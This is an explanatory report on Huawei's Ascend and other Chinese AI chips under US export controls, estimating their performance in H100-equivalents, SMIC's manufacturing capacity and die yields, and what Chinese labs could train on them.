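# Chinese-made AI chips and whether they let Chinese labs train frontier models under US export controls

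## How an AI chip is made and where export controls apply

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the accelerators that most AI developers prefer, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of them Chinese customers may buy. American rules also cover the machines that make these chips, the factories that produce them under contract and, since December 2024, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China has responded mainly by making its own accelerators. The electronics company Huawei designs the most important line, called Ascend, and increasingly relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce it. Outsiders have to estimate how many of these chips China can make and what its laboratories can train on them,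 which they do by working through the steps of production.

### From wafer to cluster

Huawei's most capable accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used the kinds of foreign inputs that American rules try to block.

Making an AI chip starts with design software, which turns a description of the circuit into a layout that a factory can print. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, lead this market. Since December 2024 a seller has needed a licence if it knows that the customer will use the software to design advanced chips for production in China. Older rules already required a licence for sales to certain buyers. In 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence after selling to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, and accepted penalties of $140 million (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

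A factory then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, projects a pattern onto it with light, and etches away the unwanted material. The process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres, determines how densely transistors can be packed. The Dutch company ASML makes the leading lithography machines, which project the pattern, while Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. Taiwan's TSMC runs the most advanced foundries, or contract chip factories. China's SMIC cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it prints its finest features by exposing the same layer several times on older ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that SMIC's best mass-produced process packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process behind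 Nvidia's newest chips, and attributes the gap to limits on the sale of advanced lithography machines to China. The Dutch government has withheld export licences for ASML's best machines since 2019, and American rules issued since October 2022 also restrict other types of chipmaking machine.

The factory cuts the finished wafer into dies. A 910C has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, each about 665 square millimetres. Defects occur roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and the yield (the share of dies that work) drops steeply as dies grow. TSMC made some of the dies for the 910C, which spared SMIC part of these losses. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei in violation of the controls.

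Logic dies need memory that can keep them supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, joined by vertical connections through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, only recently began producing HBM in quantity, and domestic supply falls well short of what Chinese chip designers want. Huawei can instead use LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, but it delivers data more slowly. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found HBM stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix, and the December 2024 export controls now cover such memory.

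In packaging, a manufacturer mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine copper wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. One bad joint can waste all ten parts, so failures cost more in larger packages. TSMC leads in packaging too, followed by independent firms such as ASE and Amkor. Chinese companies, including JCET and Tongfu, are developing the same skills. US rules treat packaging as part of chip production, and since January 2025 they have imposed obligations on packaging companies as well as foundries.

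A finished accelerator goes into a server, and thousands of servers joined by fast switches make a cluster. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack at very high speed. Huawei, whose chips are individually weaker, links 384 of them across 16 racks in a system called CloudMatrix 384. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made the switches for that system, through shell companies. The October 2022 rules restrict complete computers that contain controlled chips, and they require a licence for many goods bound for a Chinese "supercomputer", meaning a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.)

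Software determines how much of this hardware is doing useful work at any moment. The developers who demand the most from Nvidia's chips have spent years refining its software, CUDA. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Huawei can improve CANN without an American licence, so progress at this step is limited by engineering effort and the number of skilled users.

### The rules on machines, foundries and memory

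The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, had two relevant tools before 2022. Its Entity List names organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve, and SMIC has been on it since 2020, according to the compliance-data firm Kharon. A 2020 "foreign direct product" rule extended the licence requirement to goods made abroad with American technology when the supplier knew Huawei would receive them.

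On October 7, 2022 the bureau moved from named companies to whole classes of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the step by China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and by surveillance that violates human rights. It put specified chipmaking machines on the control list. It also attached a licence requirement to any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, that a supplier knows will go to an advanced Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for such a factory:

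- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise from the surface instead of lying flat
- DRAM with a half-pitch, roughly the width of its finest repeated lines, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds face a presumption of denial, while the bureau decides case by case on foreign-owned factories in China. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced production in China, even when they handle no American goods. This requirement matters because chipmaking machines need constant servicing.

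A year later, on October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its machine controls to more types of machine and to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also contains the first serious attempt to police foundries. The bureau gave foundries warning signs to look for in a customer's design and put 13 Chinese chip-design entities on the Entity List, so that a foundry anywhere would need a licence to send them the chips it made for them. TSMC's Ascend dies show how much these controls depend on foundries knowing who their customers really are.

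The United States placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes the package, which covers HBM from American and many foreign factories, 24 more types of chipmaking machine and three types of software tool. It also added 140 entities to the Entity List. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) presumes that every integrated circuit in the world was produced with at least one tool that is American or uses American technology. A machine built in Asia can therefore fall under American law because it contains a single controller chip, if the seller knows it is going to a Chinese factory that the Entity List specifically marks for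 this rule.

Gaps in the controls limited their effect. Suppliers had until December 31 to comply with the HBM rule, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China that month. The bureau also exempts countries it trusts to run their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues say those governments often adopt matching controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese factories stock up in the meantime. ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a lithography machine capable of 7-nanometre production. CXMT, the company China's HBM supply depends on most, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025.

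On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced further controls on foundries in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to export certain advanced chips unless one of three conditions is met. An approved designer can attest that the chip falls below the performance limit, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and other embargoed places and verify the number of transistors, or an approved packaging company can verify the number. The count helps because tens of billions of transistors are hard to hide from the firm that assembles the chip, even if the customer is a shell company that hides its owner.

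That rule was still in force in mid-2026, and the changes after it were smaller. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself breach the controls. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change during trade talks and set a new starting date of November 10, 2026. Miller & Chevalier noted that the change would take effect automatically on that date unless it was delayed again. Enforcement grew heavier in the meantime. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over machines it had re-exported from South Korea without a licence. Policy on finished Nvidia chips has changed separately. Some sales to China have been subject to case-by-case review since January 2026, and a rule against remote use followed in November, which the Select Committee on the CCP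 welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Training compute and utilisation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. A common rule of thumb for pretraining, the stage that starts from random weights and a huge body of text, is

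training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Of the six operations, two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

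Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs don't reach this peak because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips, and this idle time grows with the size of the cluster. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and finish the example model in 35 days. At 20 percent, they take 69 days, and the developer would need twice as many chips to finish in 35.

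Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak computing rate by that of Nvidia's H100. For example, 200,000 chips with half the H100's peak rate count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses this measure to compare Huawei with Nvidia, but expects it to overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's because it leaves out memory, networking and software.

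Running a trained model, called inference, puts different demands on a chip than training does. In the prefill stage, the model reads its whole input at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do so. In the decode stage, the model writes one token at a time, and the chip must read the active weights from memory for each token. If those weights fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can write at most 40 tokens per second for a single user, and one that reads 1.6 terabytes per second can write at most 16, even if both have the same logic dies. Serving many users together spreads the time for each read across them but does not eliminate it.

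Slow memory also hampers training. After pretraining, developers shape a model's behaviour and skills through post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating the attempts is decode work, which slow memory holds back. Patel and colleagues judge LPDDR and similar memory unsuitable for leading models partly for this reason, although a developer could in principle generate the attempts on one kind of chip and update the weights on another.

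A frontier-class model is one at or near the general capability of the strongest publicly available models when it is released, so a training run that would have produced one two years ago may not produce one today. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with enough hardware for inference can then use the model, even if they could not have trained it, so more organisations have frontier weights than can produce them.

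### The chain of estimates

Estimating what Chinese chips can train starts with counting the parts available to make them. Suppose an accelerator needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and China has two million good dies and four million good stacks in a year. The dies would suffice for a million accelerators, but the memory would suffice for only 500,000, before any losses in packaging. Doubling SMIC's output of logic dies would not raise that limit. Estimates of China's accelerator production can therefore differ severalfold because of disagreements about memory supply, even among people who agree on how many logic dies its factories can make.

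The year's supply in H100-equivalents is the number of finished accelerators multiplied by the performance of each. Stockpiled parts and imported or rented Nvidia hardware add to that supply. The analyst then has to estimate how much of the total one developer could gather in one cluster, at what utilisation it would run and for how long, and compare the resulting number of operations with what a frontier-class model requires. Errors in these estimates multiply, so an analyst who overestimates both performance per chip and utilisation by a third overestimates training compute by nearly 80 percent.

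## Measuring what one Ascend chip can do

Chip companies advertise accelerators by their peak arithmetic rate, which depends on how many bits represent each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits usually at least doubles the rate, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, but it also reduces precision. Developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats and use FP4 mainly to run finished models. A chip's FP4 rate, usually the highest one announced, is therefore a poor guide to how fast the chip can train a model.

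Nvidia also quotes "sparse" rates, which apply only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. Few models meet that condition, so analysts use the lower "dense" rates. The H100 reaches 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in dense FP8 and twice that in sparse FP8. Comparing Nvidia's sparse rate with Huawei's dense rate would make Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's look half as high as it is.

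The table gives dense rates for Huawei's recent and planned chips and for three generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware lists the memory and bandwidth of the 910C and 950 series. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports Huawei's latest targets for the 960 and 970. The B300 is the 2025 version of Nvidia's Blackwell design, and Rubin is Blackwell's successor.

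| Chip | Date | Logic dies (mm²) | FP8 (petaflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2 × ~665 | none; 0.78 in FP16 | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 2 × ~400 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 2 × ~400 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 (plan) | unknown | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.01 |
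| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 (plan) | unknown | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 1.01 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (plan) | unknown | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 1.82 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 × 814 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2 × ~800 or more | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 | 2 × ~800 or more, plus small I/O dies | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 8.84 |

### Converting to H100-equivalents

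Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense FP8 rates. For either version of the 950 this gives

1,000 teraflops ÷ 1,979 teraflops ≈ 0.51.

The 910C has no native FP8 arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares the two chips in FP16 instead:

780 teraflops ÷ 989 teraflops ≈ 0.79.

By this measure Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is more than a third weaker than the 910C it replaces, mainly because it contains less silicon. It has about 800 square millimetres of logic, 40 percent less than the 910C's roughly 1,330. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made this cut to improve yield, since it expected to rely more on SMIC for the 950. Huawei also used some of the remaining area to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a block of data at once, which saves silicon but doesn't suit software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style of programming, in which many small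 threads run the same program.

The 950 delivers about 0.63 H100-equivalents per 1,000 square millimetres of logic, slightly more than the 0.59 of its predecessor, the 910C. The H100 delivers 1.23, so Huawei still gets only about half as much arithmetic from a given area as Nvidia did in 2022.

The conversion does not show how much training speed depends on the number format. A laboratory that can train in FP8 gets 1,000 teraflops from a 950, but on a 910C it has to use FP16 and gets 780. For that laboratory, the 950 is 28 percent faster, and the 910C is worth only 0.39 of an H100 running FP8. For a laboratory that needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the 910C would be faster, because the 950's FP16 rate is probably about half its FP8 rate, or 500 teraflops. The 0.79 figure for the 910C assumes that the H100 is also running FP16.

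Chips can also ship with lower specifications than Huawei's roadmap listed. Huawei launched the 950PR on March 20, 2026 in an accelerator card called the Atlas 350, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The card reaches 1.56 petaflops in FP4 and has 112 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 petaflops and 128 gigabytes on the roadmap. If its FP8 rate is lower in the same proportion, the card provides about 0.39 H100-equivalents instead of 0.51. Huawei advertised it as 2.87 times as fast in FP4 as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can verify this ratio, because the H20 has no native FP4.

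### Memory bandwidth and the two versions of the 950

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies and the same score in H100-equivalents, but the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, the 950DT is worth 1.19 H100s, the 910C 0.96 and the 950PR 0.48. The gap with Nvidia's current products is also smaller by this measure. A B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's arithmetic rate in FP4 and 4.5 times in FP8, but only twice its bandwidth.

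The right measure of a chip's performance depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each byte it reads. In the time a 950PR reads one byte from memory, it can perform 625 operations in FP8 (10^15 operations per second divided by 1.6 × 10^12 bytes per second). A model stored in FP8 uses one byte per weight, and each token needs about two operations per weight, so the chip must process roughly 310 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy.

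Prefill easily meets that condition because a single prompt may contain thousands of tokens, but decode often doesn't. With 32 users, decode processes 32 tokens at a time, so the chip does 64 operations for each byte of weights it reads. That limits the 950PR to about 10 percent of its peak rate and the 950DT to about 26 percent.

Huawei designed the two versions around this difference. It kept scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT and gave the 950PR a slower memory, which Huawei also calls HBM but Epoch AI believes is closer to LPDDR. Epoch AI finds that the 950PR's nearest Nvidia counterpart is the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same FP4 rate and bandwidth, rather than the B300. The 950DT may have less memory than the headline figure. Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes, because that configuration uses shorter memory stacks, which CXMT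 is more likely to be able to mass-produce.

Huawei's naming also links the faster version to training, since DT stands for decode and training, and PR for prefill and recommendation. The 950PR is a poor training chip, especially for some stages. Pretraining processes large batches of tokens together, much as prefill does, so slow memory matters less. The H100, which developers have used to train many leading models, has a ratio similar to the 950PR's, at about 590 FP8 operations per byte. A developer could pretrain on 950PRs, but would need about twice as many of them as H100s, before allowing for Huawei's weaker software. Slow memory is a bigger problem when the chip updates the weights, because that step moves several stored values per parameter and does little arithmetic with each. It is a bigger problem still in reinforcement learning, where the model spends long periods in decode. For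 that work a developer would want 950DTs, 910Cs or Nvidia chips.

### Performance per dollar

The chips can also be ranked by cost, and that ranking shifted sharply during 2026. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offered about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips offered the same bandwidth per dollar.

By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the rise at 60 percent. At the higher price, and with the B300 still at $40,000, the comparison becomes:

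| Per dollar | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,255 | B300 at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic (gigaflops) | 100 | 54 | 338 |
| FP8 arithmetic (gigaflops) | 50 | 27 | 113 |
| Memory bandwidth (MB/s) | 200 | 107 | 200 |

The B300 now has more than six times the 950DT's FP4 performance, about four times its FP8 performance and nearly twice its bandwidth. These ratios measure how competitive Huawei would be in an open market. But Nvidia can't sell its best Blackwell chips directly in China, so buyers there have to compare the 950DT with smuggled chips, rented ones or other domestic ones. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. At the September price, they would cost about $6 billion.

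### The roadmap after September 2026

Huawei first published a multi-year Ascend roadmap in September 2025. Caixin Global (2025) gives the original dates: the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT late that year, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028.

A year later, at Huawei Connect in Shanghai, rotating chairman Wang Tao moved up part of this schedule. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to the text of his speech in e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*. The 970 is still due in 2028, and a 980 is due in 2029. Wang also described a system of 4,096 chips with 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8, or 1.95 petaflops per chip, which is in line with the 2 petaflops in the table.

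Apart from its date, the 960DT is essentially the 960 that Huawei promised in 2025. The larger changes are in FP4. The 960PR's rate of 8 petaflops is double what Huawei had led people to expect, according to the headline of Shilov (2026), *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The 970's FP4 target rose from 8 petaflops to 14, while its FP8 target slipped from 4 to 3.6. Converting by FP8 therefore lowers the 970 from 2.02 H100-equivalents to 1.82, even though its FP4 target rose by 75 percent. The 980's FP8 target of 7.2 petaflops would make it equivalent to 3.64 H100s.

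Most of these gains have to come from using more silicon. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one that packs transistors only about 20 percent more densely. If the circuit design and clock speed stayed the same, doubling the 950's FP8 rate would take about 1,600 square millimetres of logic, and the 970's target would take about 2,400 (800 × 3.6 ÷ 1.2). Better circuits could reduce these areas, but Huawei will probably still need larger dies or more dies per package. A 960DT built this way would use twice as much of SMIC's output as a 950DT and twice the memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 144. Each chip would be more powerful, but Huawei would get little or no extra total computing power from the same supply of wafers and memory.

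AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) describes the new date, the first quarter of 2027, as a launch date, and large deliveries can come well after a launch. The 950DT was due only one quarter earlier, so Huawei may well be selling both chips for much of 2027. Huawei launched the 950PR on time, but in a card with 22 percent less FP4 performance than planned.

### How many years behind Nvidia

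Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The estimate starts from the 950DT, which is due in late 2026 and has half the FP8 rate of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expected the 970 to be the first Ascend chip close to the B200, the original Blackwell chip, which arrived in late 2024. That again implies a lag of about four years.

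Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will continue to lag Nvidia's, because Nvidia can use every method open to Huawei and starts from a manufacturing process about twice as dense as SMIC's. TSMC also plans to more than double the size of its largest packages between 2026 and 2028, which would let Nvidia put more dies in each one.

Huawei's long-term solution is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will probably use stacked logic in its Feynman generation in 2028. With two layers made on TSMC's newest process, Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times the 137 million of an unstacked Ascend made on SMIC's next process.

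Huawei's September targets change the size of the lag on some measures:

- In FP8, the 960DT would match the H100 more than four years after that chip's release, and the 970 would still be about 20 percent short of the B200 in 2028.
- In FP4, the 960PR would come close to the B200's 9 petaflops in the third quarter of 2027, a little under three years after it.
- In memory bandwidth, the 960DT would pass the B200's 8 terabytes per second in early 2027, a little over two years after it.

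FP8 is the most relevant of these for pretraining, and Epoch AI's upper figure of a four-year lag in FP8 looks right or slightly generous to Huawei. The shorter lag in bandwidth helps explain why Chinese developers have adopted Ascends for running models sooner than for training them.

Nvidia's chips are improving quickly, so the performance gap can grow even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind. In FP8, Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT, while Rubin will be almost nine times as fast as the 960DT. Epoch AI, which compares the companies in FP4, expected the gap to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, although the 960PR's higher rate should make it smaller.

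Huawei's defenders argue that single chips are the wrong thing to compare. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the effective gap is narrowing through packaging, optical networking and the joint design of hardware and software. Linking more chips can partly make up for weak ones, but the buyer then has to obtain, power and coordinate more of them.

### Other Chinese designers

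Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce, so errors in the estimates for its rivals have less effect on the national total.

Cambricon, based in Beijing, is the most prominent of them. Its main chips are the Siyuan 590 and the newer 690. SMIC makes both on an older 7-nanometre process than the one used for the 950. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that up to 300,000 of the 500,000 would be 590s and 690s, and that only about a fifth of the company's largest dies work. More than half of Cambricon's orders come from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware says the 690 could be a credible alternative to older Nvidia designs for some work if it meets its performance targets, though it would still be well behind Blackwell.

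Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators, which they can use in their own large cloud businesses. Epoch AI names both, along with the start-up Biren, among the companies now increasing production. Alibaba is still likely to buy more from Cambricon as it builds new data centres. Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX sell competing chips. Cambricon is asking 20 to 30 percent more for the 690 than it did in July, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their prices by about as much.

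## Estimating how many processor dies SMIC can make

The supply of logic dies depends on how many wafers SMIC can process, how many dies fit on each wafer and how many of those dies work. SMIC does not publish these figures for its advanced processes, so analysts infer them from phone teardowns, equipment purchases and a formula that relates yield to die size.

### Printing fine features with older machines

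The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how closely it can print lines. The smallest half-pitch, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA,

where NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide an angle of light the lens can collect, and k cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. SMIC relies on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water under the lens that allows an NA of 1.35. In theory they can print lines 72 nanometres apart, and in practice they manage about 80. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which SMIC cannot buy, use light of 13.5 nanometres.

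SMIC's newest process nevertheless has wires only 32.5 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured them by slicing up a Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. The spacing suggests that SMIC uses self-aligned quadruple patterning. In this method, the factory prints lines at a spacing its machine can manage, coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the walls are half as far apart as the lines were. Repeating the process with the walls as the starting lines halves the spacing again. SMIC seems to make the fins of its transistors the same way, starting from lines printed 128 nanometres apart and ending with fins 32 nanometres apart.

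Most of the extra steps are deposition and etching. SMIC also needs more exposures, because the method produces only long parallel lines, which further masks must cut into usable pieces. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), so it can process only 110 an hour when a layer needs three exposures. Each mask also has to line up with the pattern beneath it to within a few nanometres, and every additional step could ruin a die. TSMC's N6 process has nearly the same density, but Ahmad and Wagner saw no need for quadruple patterning in its wiring.

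### What N+2, N+3 and N+4 mean

SMIC numbers its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and so on, counting from its older 14-nanometre generation. Outsiders translate these names into nanometres inconsistently, describing N+3 as both a 7-nanometre and a 5-nanometre process, so transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is.

| Process | Chips | Transistors (millions per mm²) | Comparable process |
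|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000s (2023), 9010, 9020 | about 93, inferred from cell size | TSMC N7 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 (2025), Ascend 950, Ascend 960 | 113 | TSMC N6 (108) |
| SMIC N+4 | Ascend 970 (2028, expected) | 138, estimated | TSMC N5 |
| SMIC N+5 | none announced | 164, estimated | Intel 18A, high-performance version |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin | 224 | |

The teardown firm TechInsights reached a similar view of N+3. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* finds that N+3 falls well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes. The "5 nanometre" label would suit N+4 better.

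Density also doesn't measure power consumption. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of it to SMIC's manufacturing process.

They think each step towards N+4 is plausible by itself, but expect the steps together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. Two more wiring layers would probably need quadruple patterning. N+5 would have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which SMIC has not yet done in production. Huawei's plans for the 970 therefore depend on a process that is likely to start with more defects than N+3 has now.

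### From defects to good dies

Suppose defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has D × A defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−D × A).

Epoch AI uses this relationship to compare phone chips with accelerators. It takes the Kirin 9020, which measures 137 square millimetres (1.37 square centimetres), and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. The defect rate is then

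D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per square centimetre.

At that rate, the yield is exp(−0.26 × 4) ≈ 35 percent for a 400-square-millimetre die like the one in the Ascend 950, and 18 percent for a 665-square-millimetre die from the 910C.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to the area of 177 dies of 400 square millimetres each. Some dies are lost at the round edge, so the usual correction subtracts π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 400) ≈ 33, which leaves about 143. At 35 percent yield, 50 of these work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each.

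Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT, or 1.07 million chips in all. SMIC would need

1,070,000 ÷ 25 ÷ 12 ≈ 3,500 wafers a month.

Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below. The 950s would use about 6 percent of that capacity.

The older 910C needs far more wafers for the same number of chips. Only about 80 of its dies fit on a wafer, and at 18 percent yield 14 of them work, enough for seven chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If SMIC made all their dies, it would need about 5,000 wafers a month, more than the 950s need, for less than half as many chips. Huawei gave up performance when it shrank the dies for the 950, but it gets more than three times as many chips from each wafer.

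The formula also shows why TSMC's density advantage would more than double the number of working dies per wafer. A circuit that fills 400 square millimetres on N+3 would take up roughly 200 on N3P, if all of it shrank equally. At SMIC's defect rate, 59 percent of those smaller dies would work, and a wafer would provide about 180 good ones instead of 50. TSMC probably has a lower defect rate as well.

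### Testing the yield assumptions

The 70 percent figure is Epoch AI's assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The table halves and doubles the defect rate.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 137 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Wafers a month for 1.07 million 950s | Wafers a month for 430,000 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 84% | 59% | 42% | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% | 3,500 | 5,000 |
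| 0.52 | 49% | 12% | 3% | 10,000 | 28,000 |

Under the middle row's assumptions, the formula gives a yield of 18 percent for a 910C die, close to the reported yield of about a fifth for Cambricon's largest dies. But those dies use an older process than the 950, and N+3 could have more defects because it has more difficult steps.

Defects also tend to cluster. Several defects on the same die spoil only that die, so large dies do better than the simple formula predicts. A common variant, Y = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^−α, accounts for this, and a smaller α means more clustering. With α set to 2, and still assuming that 70 percent of phone chips work, the estimated yield rises to 41 percent at 400 square millimetres and 26 percent at 665.

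Salvaging dies with defects could make a larger difference. An accelerator contains many copies of the same arithmetic core, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly lower performance. With an average of 1.04 defects per 400-square-millimetre die, 35 percent of dies have no defect and 37 percent have exactly one. If Huawei could use half of the dies with one defect, the effective yield would rise to 54 percent and making the 950s would take only 2,300 wafers a month. The Atlas 350's lower-than-planned performance is consistent with this practice, but a lower clock speed could also explain it.

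Packaging losses, by contrast, increase the number of wafers needed. In its model of earlier Ascend production, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. At that rate, the 950s need 4,400 wafers a month instead of 3,500. The 950PR also seems to contain separate dies for input and output, which require more silicon, though Huawei could have them made on an older process.

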